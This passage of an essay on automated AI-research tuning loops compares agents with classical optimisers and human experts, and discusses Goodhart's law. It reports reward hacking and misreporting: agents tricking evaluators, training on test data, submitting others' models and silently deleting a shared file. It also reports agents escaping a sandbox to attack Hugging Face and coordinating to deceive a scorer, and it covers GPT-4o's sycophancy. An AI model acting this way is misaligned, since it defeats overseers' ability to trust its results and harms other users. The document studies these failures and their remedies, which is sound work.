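Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal along with the cloud's centre, width and shape, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials. It can replace the proposal with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its cloud using all the results, including those from the model's candidates.

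One trial shows what the language model can add. CMA-ES had proposed long attention windows throughout, a device batch size of 61 and a total batch size of 133,143. The language model switched to short windows, which save memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPU hardware. It also raised one of the learning rates. The new configuration was the best in that run up to that point. CMA-ES has no built-in information about memory use or GPU hardware, though it might find such improvements by trial and error.

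The language model's candidates were not better than the others on average. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model's candidates made up 32% of trials and produced 25% of the improvements (6 of 24). The main benefit may be more consistent results. With Qwen3.5-27B, the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.0005, from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone. Giving the model more control eventually made results worse, and when Qwen3.5-27B supplied the candidates for 80% of trials, the average score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

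### How firm the result is

Three seeds are too few to rank the methods at the top of the table. TPE beat the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by 0.0002, while the scores of each varied between seeds by about ten times as much. The same problem applies to the claim that Centaur needs only a very small language model to beat every classical method, since that version scored 0.9766, also 0.0002 from TPE.

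The 24 hours did not include the time the language models took to respond, which favoured the agents. If an agent needed a minute to write each new version of the file, it would complete about 240 trials in a real day instead of 288, while TPE picks its next trial almost instantly. The classical methods benefited from human preparation. People chose the range for each setting, and the list of settings came from variables that Karpathy had thought worth naming at the top of his script. The confined agent had the same list, but in ordinary use somebody must draw one up before TPE can start.

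The agents were also weaker than the one Karpathy described in his reply. They could not search the internet, read papers or use tools to analyse code.

Ferreira and colleagues have since extended the comparison to five to eight seeds per method and added two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 are now tied, averaging 0.9755 and 0.9753. The agent confined to the 14 settings scores 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7, so its poor result in the original table came largely from using Qwen. A strong model can search a list of settings about as well as TPE does.

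Centaur with Opus 4.6 still leads at 0.9738, but its advantage over TPE is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). With the two later models, Centaur does slightly worse than TPE. It's hard to say whether this reflects a difference between the models or chance variation between seeds.

These models are no longer the strongest. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and tools, compared newer ones on nanoGPT speedruns, which aim to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Claude Fable and Opus 5 led whether the models had equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text to write, so their advantage did not come only from running more trials. However, the results were noisy, and the comparison covered only language models, so it does not show how TPE would have done.

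All of this concerns trials that take minutes. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLLMResearch* that classical tools and agent loops both rely on many trials that each need little compute, while a single training run of a seven-billion-parameter model can take hundreds of GPU hours.

### What code edits look like

If agents and TPE are about equally good at searching a list, the case for agents depends on what they can gain by going outside it, such as by editing code. The reruns of Karpathy's task give little sign that editing code helps. With Opus 4.6, the agent free to edit code tied with the one confined to the list, and with Opus 4.7 it did worse. The result from Karpathy's own agent gives some reason to doubt this finding, because it reached 0.9697 on a slower chip, better than any average in the comparison, although it had a head start from an earlier session.

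*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of such edits. Teams of agents worked on three training tasks. Each agent had a specialty, such as architecture or the optimizer, and the agents shared a log of every trial. No human chose a proposal or repaired a failed run. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 (3.8%) produced improvements that the loop kept.

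The largest gain came on a 12-layer nanochat model, where the agents raised the CORE score from 0.1618 to 0.2244, a 38.7% increase. One agent noticed that the layers with short attention windows were using a slow routine. It switched all 12 layers to long windows, which allowed a faster routine, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text, raising the number of tokens per parameter from 12 to 100 and then 130. Faster attention alone could hardly save enough time for a tenfold increase, so the original recipe had probably left much of its time budget unused.

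A classical search could have found most of this gain if its list of options had included both the attention change and the amount of training text. Ning and colleagues present the attention change as a rewrite of the program, but the list that Ferreira and colleagues used has an option for long windows in every layer, and the amount of training text is just a number. The agent added a diagnosis, from which the others learned why the change worked and what to do with the time it saved.

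Other edits are harder to express as settings. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, the agents added a gate to each attention head's output and changed the loss the model uses when it adapts during evaluation. The first version of the new loss scored well but was 2,056 bytes over the size limit. In a later trial, the agents saved enough space elsewhere to make it fit. Together, the agents' changes in this task improved the score by 0.81% over their starting point, which was already the best public entry.

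In the third task, the agents trained an image classifier to 96% accuracy in 4.59% less time. They skipped checks used only for logging, shortened the training, and then changed the learning-rate warm-up to restore the lost accuracy.

Ning and colleagues count 157 of the 1,197 trials (13.1%) as architecture changes. They call this a lower bound because agents with other specialties sometimes restructured code too. They also say the agents combined and adapted known techniques and invented nothing as novel as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

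In 200 Parameter Golf trials, agents with the shared log found 16 improvements, and agents without it found 3. TPE and CMA-ES have this kind of memory built in. The study compared teams of agents with each other but not with a classical search, so its results don't show how much the freedom to edit code helped.

### Settings alone against free editing

Zhong, Li and colleagues made that comparison in *Automating ML for Science* (2026). They asked agents to improve published machine-learning models in scientific fields, with eight GPUs and 12 hours per task. A separate agent then scored the results on a held-out set. For six of the benchmarks, they also ran Claude Opus 4.6 with restrictions that let it tune the existing settings using random search and TPE but not change the loss or the architecture.

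| Benchmark | Gain from settings only | Gain from free editing, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 4.6% | 47.9% |

Free editing won on all six, often by a wide margin. This is the best evidence for Karpathy's side of the argument, and Amazon's experience also supports it, since changing settings alone did not beat a manual baseline there. But part of the margin arose because CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta had already searched over their models' settings, which left little for a second search to find. On DART-Eval and TIDMAD, where the original settings were fixed, a search over settings achieved almost half of the full gain.

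Most of the successful edits were also well known. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced one standard object detector with another, which anyone could have put on a list of options. PFDelta, where the task is to predict how power flows through a grid, required more insight. The agent added a smoother form of the evaluation measure to the training loss. Only two of the four runs found this approach. They gained about 65%, while the other two gained about 30%.

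The clearest example of a change outside any list of training settings came when Zhong and colleagues added instructions that pushed the agent towards bolder ideas. The agent used the neural network's prediction as a starting point for solving the grid's equations directly, which cut the error by 91%. But the benchmark did not measure prediction time, and a conventional solver can find the exact answer on grids this small without a neural network. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the network had become more useful.

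### Agents that write the list

A list of settings can also include pieces of code, once someone has written them. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) had an agent write such pieces. They first ran Karpathy's loop on four spreadsheet-style datasets. After 50 trials per dataset, the loop was 0.1% behind a classical search with the same number of trials, and it cost $20 to $50 per dataset.

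They then had an agent write about 60 alternative pieces of code for a simple neural network, including ways to prepare the data, layer designs and optimizers. This cost about $10, and the agent didn't need the datasets. TPE then searched over these alternatives and the numerical settings together. On the same four datasets, this method finished 1.3% ahead of the ordinary classical search.

In the full test, which covered 45 datasets and five types of model, the gains were smaller, averaging 0.6%. One model, RealMLP, did not benefit, probably because its creators had already tuned its defaults on many datasets. Sergazinov and colleagues examined 18 datasets more closely and found that the best combination of options was different for each one. This suits TPE, which can try many combinations, better than an agent that keeps returning to the same few techniques.

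*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tested different ways of splitting the work between an agent and a classical algorithm, on problems such as tuning hyperparameters and databases. An agent in charge throughout scored 0.569, where higher is better. A fixed Gaussian process, a classical method that fits a smooth surface to past results, scored 0.451, and an agent that could only adjust the Gaussian process scored 0.516. When the agent ran only the early trials and a classical algorithm called TuRBO took over, the score was 0.570. The agent's background knowledge therefore seems most useful at the start, when there are few results to learn from.

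In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), the agent directs the search but leaves the statistical modelling to a classical optimiser. The agent can narrow the search ranges or redefine the problem partway through, as a person tuning by hand would.

Ideas from older search algorithms can also improve the loop when an agent writes every candidate. *GEAR* (Jeddi and Le, 2026) replaced Karpathy's hill climbing with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of good versions, as AlphaEvolve does, and combines them. All three variants tested beat the original loop with the same amount of computing.

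## The view that loops improve the score and not the goal

A better search method finds higher scores sooner, but some critics doubt that higher scores mean much progress toward the goal. Their argument starts from Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. An overnight tuning loop puts that pressure on its score, which is only a proxy for the goal, about a hundred times.

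### Four ways a measure stops working

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

The regressional kind comes from chance. An imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so a search for high scores also finds candidates with favourable errors. The autoresearch loop is exposed to this because it keeps candidates whose lead is smaller than the noise between runs. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this kind of error. It is the mildest kind, because the top-scoring candidate is usually still the best bet even if its score is too high. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that this is just ordinary error, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going wrong unexpectedly. That may be right as a definition, but a loop compares so many candidates that ordinary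 error can fill its log with false improvements.

In the extremal kind, the proxy follows the goal within the range people have seen, but the search goes outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Dan Woods's laptop model is a plausible example from tuning. After its parameters were cut to two bits each, good-looking text no longer indicated that it could use tools.

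The causal kind arises when something else makes the proxy and the goal rise together, so raising the proxy directly does not improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising language models against an automatic judge, uses answer length as an example. Better answers may tend to be longer because they contain more information. A loop that tunes an assistant's instructions could therefore raise the judge's score by asking for longer answers, without giving users any more information.

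The adversarial kind needs a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A loop has the same structure, because an agent told to lower a number may do it by changing something people assumed was fixed, such as how the evaluator measures time. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this kind aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies, but it correctly warned that later models might be strong enough.

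These mechanisms explain why a score stops working. Someone running a loop also needs to know which of three failures has occurred, because each needs a different repair:

- The proxy omits something that matters.
- The agent exploits a flaw in the evaluator.
- The average improves while an important group of cases gets worse.

People often call all three "gaming the metric", but only the exploit involves anything like cheating. In the other two cases, the agent can follow every rule and report every number accurately.

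### Why more trials can make it worse

Running many iterations, which is the core of the case for loops, can harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. When such gaps are fairly common, heavy optimisation can become useless for the goal or even harmful to it, which they call the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

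Suppose real improvements can make a program at most three times as fast, but one candidate in 1,000 triggers a timing bug that makes it look 100 times as fast. The chance that the top score comes from the bug is 5% after 50 trials and 95% after 3,000. A person tuning by hand would probably never run into the bug, but a long automated search almost certainly would, and it would keep the result.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports this pattern in real searches. Agents using three frontier models optimised code against public tests, and the researchers then measured the same code on hidden, more realistic tasks. In 73.8% of the optimisations of GPU programs, the public score rose and the hidden one did not. For algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share of such false gains rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100.

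The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, which usually means scoring well on a test by defeating its purpose. But the study also counts legitimate changes whose gains did not carry over beyond the test. The distinction matters little to a company that wants faster software, because it gains nothing in either case.

This is strong evidence for the sceptics, but it doesn't show that loops in general improve only the score. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model and a different measure, and A-Train's speedups carried over to new datasets. In both cases, somebody checked each result on something other than the number the agent had been optimising.

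### When the proxy leaves something out

The best-documented case of an omission is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. No autonomous agent was involved. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

OpenAI's process resembles a tuning loop that people run. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the combined model. The training itself also optimises a score. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

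The model's scores on stored test questions were generally fine, and a small A/B test, which compared the behaviour of users given the new version with that of other users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague concerns.

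The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

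Users probably did like the answers, and nothing in this case suggests that the measurements were wrong. But they didn't cover whether answers that agreed with users were good for them.

An A/B test is normally better evidence than a score on stored data, because real people are using the product. But this one measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and the same ratings were now part of the training reward. A test that measures what the optimiser was already trying to increase can confirm that it increased, but is weak evidence that increasing it was a good idea.

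OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A hill-climbing loop tests each new change on top of the earlier ones, so it would detect a combination that lowered the score, but not damage to anything the score doesn't measure. Listen Labs found this when its agent deleted a feature that the test did not cover.

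### When the agent exploits the evaluator

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. These small programs carry out calculations on Nvidia's GPUs. The company said its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard software library for machine learning.

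Outside testers could not reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels traced this to a memory flaw that the system had found in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the flaw let the system skip the check that a kernel gave correct answers. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that such a search "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

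Sakana then rebuilt the evaluator to test each kernel under more varied conditions. Its follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks, with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Old results also had to be rechecked, because a fast kernel that had passed the original checks was no longer good enough evidence by itself. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or contained only PyTorch code, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

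The language model behind that archive, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024. The broadest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

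| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking is uncertain where models are close together. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

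Its definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

Even the lowest rate matters in a loop, because a loop runs many trials. If each trial had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 trials would be 55%. At 4.1%, it would be over 98%. One cheat can be enough to spoil the result, because the loop keeps whatever scores best and false scores are often extremely good. These figures are only a rough guide, since a trial in a tuning loop may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than a Gray Swan scenario.

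The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar evidence when it checked for banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. Every model it checked attempted some, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both are older than the leading models in Gray Swan's table, and hacking tasks may lead to more rule-breaking than ordinary work does.

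The consequences can also spread beyond the test. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

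### When the average hides a loss

A score can mislead if it is an average, even when it covers everything important and the evaluator has no flaws. Suppose a model's score is the mean over ten regions of the world. A change lowers the score by 0.085 in two regions and raises it by 0.022 in the other eight. The average rises by 0.0006, so the loop keeps the change even though it makes the model much worse in two regions.

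Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) observed something close to this in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*. They gave an agent the fire component of the Ecosystem Demography model, which simulates vegetation across the globe, and asked it to improve predictions of how much land burns. The agent had to find one formula for the whole world from inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant productivity. It could not use latitude or longitude, write rules for named regions or add outside data.

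The existing model predicts too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. The obvious fix is to add a term that lowers the predictions, but that term can ruin the predictions for places that do burn, such as the boreal forests of the far north.

Srinivasan and Paragiri compared three set-ups. The first used a demanding prompt that already told the agent to check both global and regional results. The second added a paragraph encouraging it to borrow mechanisms from other fields. In the third, a separate program monitored the agent. Whenever the agent completed an evaluation or tried to stop, the program could send a summary of the evidence to a judge, a language model that had produced none of the candidates. The program could then demote a candidate the agent favoured or reopen a search the agent had ended. The agent and the judge both ran on GPT-5.5, so the judge was no more capable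 than the agent.

In the clearest run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea, one of which it had tuned more aggressively:

| Candidate | Global score (higher is better) | Change in boreal regions | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demote |
| Gentle | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accept |

The aggressive version lowered the scores of the two boreal regions by about 0.10 and 0.07, and the gentle one lowered them by 0.006 and 0.003. The global scores differ by only 0.0007, which is within the noise. Srinivasan and Paragiri say that the global score points the wrong way, but it would be fairer to say that it does not distinguish the candidates. A simple rule that accepts any candidate with a higher score would still have picked the worse one.

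The prompts did not solve the problem. An agent with only the demanding prompt found a real mechanism but still made the results worse in the boreal regions. The extra paragraph led agents to combine mechanisms earlier, but they stopped after one shallow pass and did no better in the end. The outside program made agents search longer, though in one run the extra searching only confirmed that the original formula was the best available. The permitted inputs leave out lightning, wind and fires that people start, so there may be no formula that does well everywhere.

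All this rests mainly on one complete run. Srinivasan and Paragiri do not estimate how often an average hides damage or how often a judge would catch it. The case shows that the failure happens in realistic work, but not that it is common.

### What each remedy fixes

Defenders of loops reply that these three failures come from poor design and that people can fix them. They usually propose four remedies, but no single one addresses all three failures.

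| Remedy | Proxy omits something | Agent exploits the evaluator | Average hides a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator the agent cannot edit | No help | Prevents tampering, but leaves existing flaws open | No help |
| Hidden tests | Help only if they cover what the proxy omits | Catch tricks that work only on the visible tests | Help only if someone reads the results by group |
| Several measures with limits | Protect whatever people thought to list | Catch exploits that damage another measure | Work well if people know the groups |
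| Human review | Can catch a surprise, if people act on it | Catches exploits that a reviewer recognises | Works if the reviewer sees results by group |

Locking the evaluator takes little work, and a script can enforce the lock, as in Shin's one-file rule. A lock would not have been enough for the AI CUDA Engineer, because the evaluation code people had written was already flawed. A more varied evaluator helps, but its designers can close only the loopholes they know about.

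A team can at least test how its agent behaves when it has a loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to a well-known set of coding tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits one, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. A company could plant a similar, harmless flaw in its own evaluator before letting an agent run unsupervised overnight.

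The evidence on hidden tests appears contradictory. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks, checking each against human review: hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Yet hidden tasks exposed the false gains in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

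The two studies' results probably differ because they hid different things from the agents. More tests of the same kind mainly catch an agent that has tailored its code to the visible answers. Tasks closer to real use also catch legitimate changes that are too narrow to be useful. Such tasks are more useful to a company but more expensive to build. Neither kind of check would have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless someone had thought to test for it.

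Limits on other measures turn the acceptance rule into a set of conditions. With higher scores better, a candidate replaces the incumbent only if

new score − old score > δ, and for every protected measure *i*, *M<sub>i</sub>*(new) ≥ *M<sub>i</sub>*(start) − *t<sub>i</sub>*

Here δ is a margin for noise and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the largest loss that people will tolerate on measure *i*. On the fire task, a limit of 0.02 per region would have rejected the aggressive candidate and allowed the gentle one without a judge. The rule compares each measure with its value in the starting version because small losses accumulate. If it used the latest incumbent instead, 20 accepted changes that each lowered a region's measure by 0.005 would lower it by 0.1 in total without breaking the limit.

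Such limits can reject harmless changes. With 20 protected groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless change would fail at least one check 64% of the time if the errors were independent. The limits also protect only what somebody has listed. In April 2025, OpenAI had a broad range of measures but none for sycophancy, and it said afterwards that it was adding one.

People can still notice a problem nobody has defined yet. OpenAI's testers sensed one, but the company overruled them. It has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. Human review need not slow a loop much, because reviewers only have to read the changes the loop keeps, which are usually a small fraction of those it tries. Review is harder when each change is long or when, as with Sakana's kernels, few people could spot what is wrong with it.

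Having an agent review its own work is less promising. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested having agents criticise their own changes, either at random or after a suspicious jump in the score. This cut false gains on GPU programs by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent benefit on the algorithm problems, and made things worse in some settings. A separate judge, like those used by Gabor and Lynch and by Srinivasan and Paragiri, seems a better choice.

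Rejecting a cheat may not get rid of it, because the log keeps rejected trials. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their teammates' work. When agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The habit also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

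Deleting the log would have a serious drawback, since Ning and colleagues' agents found far fewer improvements without a shared log. It may be more practical to record that a trial broke the rules but leave out the code that did it.

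## Agents against skilled people, and the pace of AI research

Even when a loop's gains are real, a skilled person might have done better with the same resources. A fair comparison has to hold five things equal:

- The starting point. Early improvements are usually the easiest, so whoever starts from the less polished version has an advantage.
- Compute. An agent with ten times as many GPU hours can win with worse ideas.
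- Calendar time. In five days an agent can work for 120 hours and a person for about 40.
- Labour. Nine agents against two people is a contest between teams of different sizes.
- Access to earlier work, such as published papers, the internet and logs of previous attempts.

No test can equalise all of these at once. An agent costs a few dollars an hour and an expert more than a hundred, so with equal budgets the agent gets far more hours. The best choice of what to hold equal depends on the question. A company that wants faster software by the end of the month cares about cost and calendar time. Someone forecasting AI progress may care more about compute, because AI companies have a limited number of GPUs for experiments.

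### RE-Bench and the value of extra time

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, set the pattern for comparing agents with skilled people with its 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench. People and agents worked on the same seven research engineering tasks, such as making a GPU kernel faster, with the same starting code and machines. The people were 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

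Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tested ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts but gained less from extra time.

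Those agents ran on 2024 models, so their scores are long out of date. But the experiment shows that a comparison at one time limit can mislead, because the losing side might win at a longer limit.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It is meant to measure how well someone designs experiments and learns from the results, separately from how well they write code. Each participant, whether a person or a model, describes experiments in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them and reports the results without knowing whether the participant is a person or a model. Each attempt is allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours of calendar time.

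The eight tasks come from AI development, for example choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can have learned the answers. In a similar task that they published, which is not part of the test, participants choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from an unfiltered pool of about five billion in nine languages. Participants see their score on a selection set as they work, and their final score comes from a held-out set.

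The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. This favours the people somewhat, because a model's result is an average over six attempts per task.

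The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if a model needs 20 hours to match the final score an expert reaches in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it would typically match the expert's final score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is very probably faster than the experts, but it is uncertain by how much. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, with an interval that includes 1. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

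A multiplier of 2.3 can come from results that are only slightly better, because progress usually slows during an attempt and a small gain in score can then take many hours of computing. For example, if doubling the compute adds three points, a model that is always three points ahead needs only half the compute to reach the same score.

This may help to explain why TasteVal contains two different trends. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring how much compute they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A forecast based on recent growth in the compute multiplier will predict much faster progress than one based on final scores.

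Newer models also make better use of long attempts, where agents were weak in RE-Bench. 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still improving after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

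TasteVal suits a loop because participants get a quick, reliable score. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the measure and the selection set on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert attempted these harder versions, and people would probably have done worse on them too. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

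### Agents against finished models

Other studies compare agents' work with what a team of people has already made. The task is post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that can answer questions and use tools.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, one benchmark to improve and ten hours on one H100. The agents could use the internet but got no starter code or training data. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over seven benchmarks. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the official assistants that companies had made from them averaged 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base models to 18.1%, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

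Companies spend thousands of GPU hours on post-training, more than the agents had, but their models have to be good at many things, while an agent had to improve only one. The agents won on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model sends instructions to other software, against 67% for Google's own version. An agent also took SmolLM3 to 91%, against 84% for the official model, even though Hugging Face had trained that model for tool use. These results show that a loop can specialise a model with little compute, but they are weak evidence about whether it could produce a good general assistant.

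The agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for training on test data, and it flagged 23 cases among five of the agents it checked. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training script and renamed the functions. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the official assistant as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, then did so several hours later after repeated failures.

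Flagged runs got the untrained model's score, so the judge presumably cleared the function-calling run that beat Google. But in other runs, the same agent repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test data, partly because the public dataset labels its test questions as training data.

In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) closed off most of these routes by hiding the test data, cutting off the internet and running the grading in a separate container. Six agents started from the same nine-billion-parameter model, with training data and working code, and had eight A100 GPUs for 16 or 24 hours per task. On the first two benchmarks in the table, the agents could also change the harness, the program through which the model runs commands and sees their output.

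| Benchmark | Starting system | Best agent | Human-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 32.9% | 53.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 55.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 8.9% | 22.4% (Kimi K3) | 20.2% |
| τ³-Bench (tool use in conversation) | 20.3% | 52.1% (Kimi K3) | 64.1% |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 4.5% | 12.5% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 21.6% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 46.7% | 63.3% (GLM 5.2) | 75.0% |
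| Average for one agent on all five | 22.7% | 38.3% (Kimi K3) | 47.3% |

The individual rows overstate the agents' performance, because each shows the best of six results, chosen after the fact. The last row is a fairer guide. Kimi K3 closed 63% of the gap between the starting system and the human-tuned model. That is a lot for a few days of unattended work, but clearly short of the human team's result.

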